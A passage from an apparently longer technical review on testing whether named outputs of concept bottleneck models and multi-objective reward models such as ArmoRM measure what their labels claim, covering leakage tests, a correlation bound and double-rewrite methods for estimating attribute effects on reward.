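
For birds, which part the researchers hid made almost no difference. In one example, the model still predicted the tail's colour with the tail blacked out. Raman and colleagues conclude that it predicts the colour from the head and body.

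This result is weaker evidence against the "tail colour" label than it seems, because the correct output for a masked image is unclear. A bird whose tail is hidden still has a tail of some colour, and the head may be the best remaining clue to it. Recolouring the tail and leaving the head alone would be a clearer test, since the "tail colour" output should then change.

The last two rows come from simple generated images in which each position holds a triangle or a square. The shapes are independent of each other, so one shape gives no clue to another. Every model in these two rows had perfect accuracy. The researchers also searched for the change outside a concept's own region that moved its output furthest:

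$$\text{leakage} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\ \max_{x'}\ \big|g_j(x') - g_j(x)\big|$$

Here $k$ is the number of concepts, and $x'$ must match $x$ inside the region for concept $j$. This "leakage" is separate from the information in the exact probabilities. The standard model, with seven layers, scored 1.000, so some pattern of irrelevant pixels could completely reverse its answers. Concept embedding models, which represent each concept with a list of numbers instead of one, scored 0.724, which is better because lower scores mean less leakage. But the table shows that they distinguished much less between relevant and irrelevant masks.

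The two tests therefore rank the models in opposite orders. For a delivery robot, ordinary edits seem the better test, because a renderer would never draw most of the patterns the search finds.

Raman and colleagues prove that correlated concepts make such shortcuts possible. Suppose a model already knows $s$ facts about other concepts. Each fact holds at least a share $\beta$ of the time, and when it holds, it predicts the unknown concept with an error of at most $\alpha$. Then some detector that uses only those facts has an error of at most

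$$\alpha + (1-\beta)^s$$

where the second term treats the facts as independent. With ten facts about a bird's head and body, $\beta = 0.3$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, the limit is about 0.08. A "tail colour" detector could then be right 92% of the time without ever looking at a tail.

More varied training data reduced the largest difference between outputs for images that shared the same value of a concept. With half of the available combinations of concepts in the training data, this difference averaged 0.06 for the triangles and squares and 0.14 for the two sets of photographs, and it was larger with fewer combinations. *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2025) changes the training method instead. It gives each concept a typical image feature and uses that feature to find the region from which the model should predict the concept.

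### Text reward models with named outputs

A text reward model scores a language model's response to a prompt, and developers train the language model to earn higher scores. Most produce a single number, but some also produce a score for each named attribute. As Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, such a model turns the prompt $x$ and the response $y$ into a list of features $f(x,y)$. Each attribute score is a weighted sum of those features:

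$$R_k(x,y) = w_k^{\top} f(x,y)$$

Training adjusts the weights $w_k$ to match ratings for attributes such as correctness and coherence.

*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) introduced ArmoRM, which has 19 such outputs. Its developers kept the features of an existing reward model fixed and trained only the final weights. A separate network uses the prompt to set how much each output counts towards the total.

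All 19 outputs share the same features, so if rewriting a response shifts the features by $\Delta f$, output $k$ changes by $w_k^{\top}\Delta f$. Making a response more verbose leaves "honesty" unchanged only if this shift is orthogonal to the "honesty" weights. Ordinary training on ratings does not guarantee this, particularly if honest answers in the training data also tend to be long. A robot with one camera network and several output layers would have the same problem.

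Developers already use these labels as training goals. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) trains language models on pairs of ArmoRM outputs, chosen from attributes such as honesty, verbosity and safety, and evaluates the models on five individual outputs. If the "honesty" output actually measured a cautious tone, training on it could make a model more cautious, and evaluating the model with the same output could make it appear more honest.

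In *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025) criticise ArmoRM for repeated concept definitions, uneven ratings across datasets, and a lack of evaluation for individual concepts. Their alternative, the concept bottleneck reward model, predicts ten concepts, from helpfulness to readability, and adds them up with weights that depend on the prompt. The language model GPT-4o supplies the training labels by judging which of two responses is better on a given concept. To reduce the number of labels needed, the method requests labels for the concepts and responses expected to be most informative. Concept accuracy rose faster than with randomly chosen requests, while accuracy at predicting the preferred response stayed about the same. We can therefore learn little about the quality of the labels from the total reward, as we saw with the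 small grid on which an agent looked for treasure.

Concept accuracy here means agreement with the judge on unedited responses, so it has the same limitation as the red-wall detector's 100%. The judge may also mix up attributes. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) found that when a language model gives several scores in one reply, the later scores are biased towards the earlier ones. Newer models may do better than the GPT-3.5-Turbo used in that experiment, but asking about each attribute separately is still safer.

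Other methods study what a text reward responds to without testing the named outputs. *reward-lens* (2026) uses 200 response pairs for most attributes to find the network layer where the preference for one response forms. The preference forms earlier in ArmoRM than in a comparable model with one output, and its depth varies more from pair to pair in ArmoRM. This locates the preference, but finding out what "honesty" measures would still require edits.

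### Rewriting a response twice

The natural way to edit text is to have a language model change one attribute and leave everything else alone. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) found that the rewriter also tends to correct typos, whatever the instruction, which makes the rewrite a fat-hand intervention.

They correct for this by rewriting the response a second time to restore the original attribute, then comparing the two rewrites. The table shows one of their examples, a film review with deliberate typos. The attribute is whether the review starts with a vowel, which should not affect the reward. Both rewrites are free of typos, so typos don't affect the comparison.

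| Version | Starts with a vowel? | Typos? | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | yes | yes | −7.6 |
| First rewrite | no | no | −5.6 |
| Second rewrite | yes | no | −5.6 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel costs 2.0. Comparing the two rewrites gives the correct answer, 0. If $\text{Re}(y, w)$ means "rewrite $y$ so that the attribute equals $w$", the estimate for a response that starts with the attribute is

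$$R\big(x, \text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,0),1)\big) - R\big(x, \text{Re}(y,0)\big)$$

and the method averages this over many responses, with the order reversed for those that start without the attribute.

Reber and colleagues tested the method by adding typos to a growing share of the words in reviews that start with a vowel. The estimates from unedited reviews and single rewrites became increasingly wrong, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero. They also tested the method on a sentiment classifier, whose output should hardly depend on length. The double-rewrite estimate again stayed near zero as they made positive reviews longer on average than negative ones.

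The correction can make a large difference for real reward models. The paper prints eight randomly chosen answers that GPT-4o rewrote for length, with ArmoRM's total reward for each version. Averaged over the eight, longer answers earn 0.019 more with single rewrites but only 0.002 more with double rewrites. Most of the rewards are between 0.08 and 0.17. Eight answers are too few to be conclusive, but they fit the researchers' suggestion that reward models' well-known preference for long answers may be mainly an artefact of biased measurement.

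Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, handle imperfect rewrites differently. They train a network to represent attributes such as length and confidence, using natural differences between responses as well as controlled rewrites. A separate term in the training objective absorbs changes that all the rewrites share, so that the network doesn't assign them to a named attribute. Liu and colleagues then reduce the reward model's dependence on an attribute by adjusting its final weights $w$:

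$$w' = w - \lambda\,\frac{w^{\top}C}{C^{\top}C}\,C$$

where $C$ is the direction in which the features move with the attribute and $\lambda$ sets the strength. (The formula leaves out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.) At $\lambda = 1$, moving the features along $C$ no longer changes the reward. Across five reward models, combining several such corrections raised average accuracy on three tests of bias by 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 percentage points. ArmoRM's outputs are also weighted sums, so the same formula might remove length from its "honesty" score.

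Both studies measure the total reward. Measuring all of ArmoRM's outputs would take little more work, because each scored text already produces 19 numbers. We could rewrite 1,000 responses for each of the 19 attributes and fill in a complete response matrix, including every output's off-target sensitivity. Reber and colleagues paid about $60 to rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice, so doing the same for 19,000 responses of similar length would cost about $46.

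The double edit could also help with robots whose reward components learned from real video. An image generator that repaints a wall may also smooth the rest of the frame. If it repaints a red wall grey and then red again, both generated frames should have similar smoothing, so we can compare the grey one with the new red one.

### Side effects that don't cancel

The double rewrite gives the right average if the unintended changes have the same distribution in both directions and their effect on the reward simply adds to the effect of everything else. Typos meet the first condition because the rewriter corrects them in both directions.

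One of the paper's examples probably doesn't meet this condition. The original response lists what a degree in criminal justice "is able to" provide. To make the sentiment negative, GPT-4o changed this to "unable to", and ArmoRM's reward fell from 0.107 to 0.039. Changing it back raised the reward to 0.109. The single and double rewrites both give an effect of about 0.07 for sentiment, but the negative version also says the opposite of the original and no longer answers the same question. Because the meaning changes whenever the sentiment does, its effect can't cancel. Liu and colleagues' shared term probably wouldn't capture this change either, because it isn't common to all rewrites.

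Some attributes don't apply to the text. When asked to change the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes, the rewriter described the clothes as "annoyingly the same size". Reber and colleagues look for such cases by reading the rewrites, and they acknowledge that judging a rewrite's quality is subjective.

Testers can avoid rewriting responses by choosing existing pairs that differ in rated verbosity but have similar ratings for everything else. The pairs may still differ in ways that nobody rated, such as tone or formatting.

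The main weakness of tests on text is that a rewrite rarely changes one attribute alone, and no program can list everything else that changed. After we move a wall in a simulator, we can compare the saved states to find every value that differs, then compute the factors from their definitions. This advantage is smaller for a component such as "discomfort", which was trained on warehouse workers' ratings. We can measure in the simulator that the robot passed somebody 20 centimetres closer, but not how much more uneasy that person should feel.
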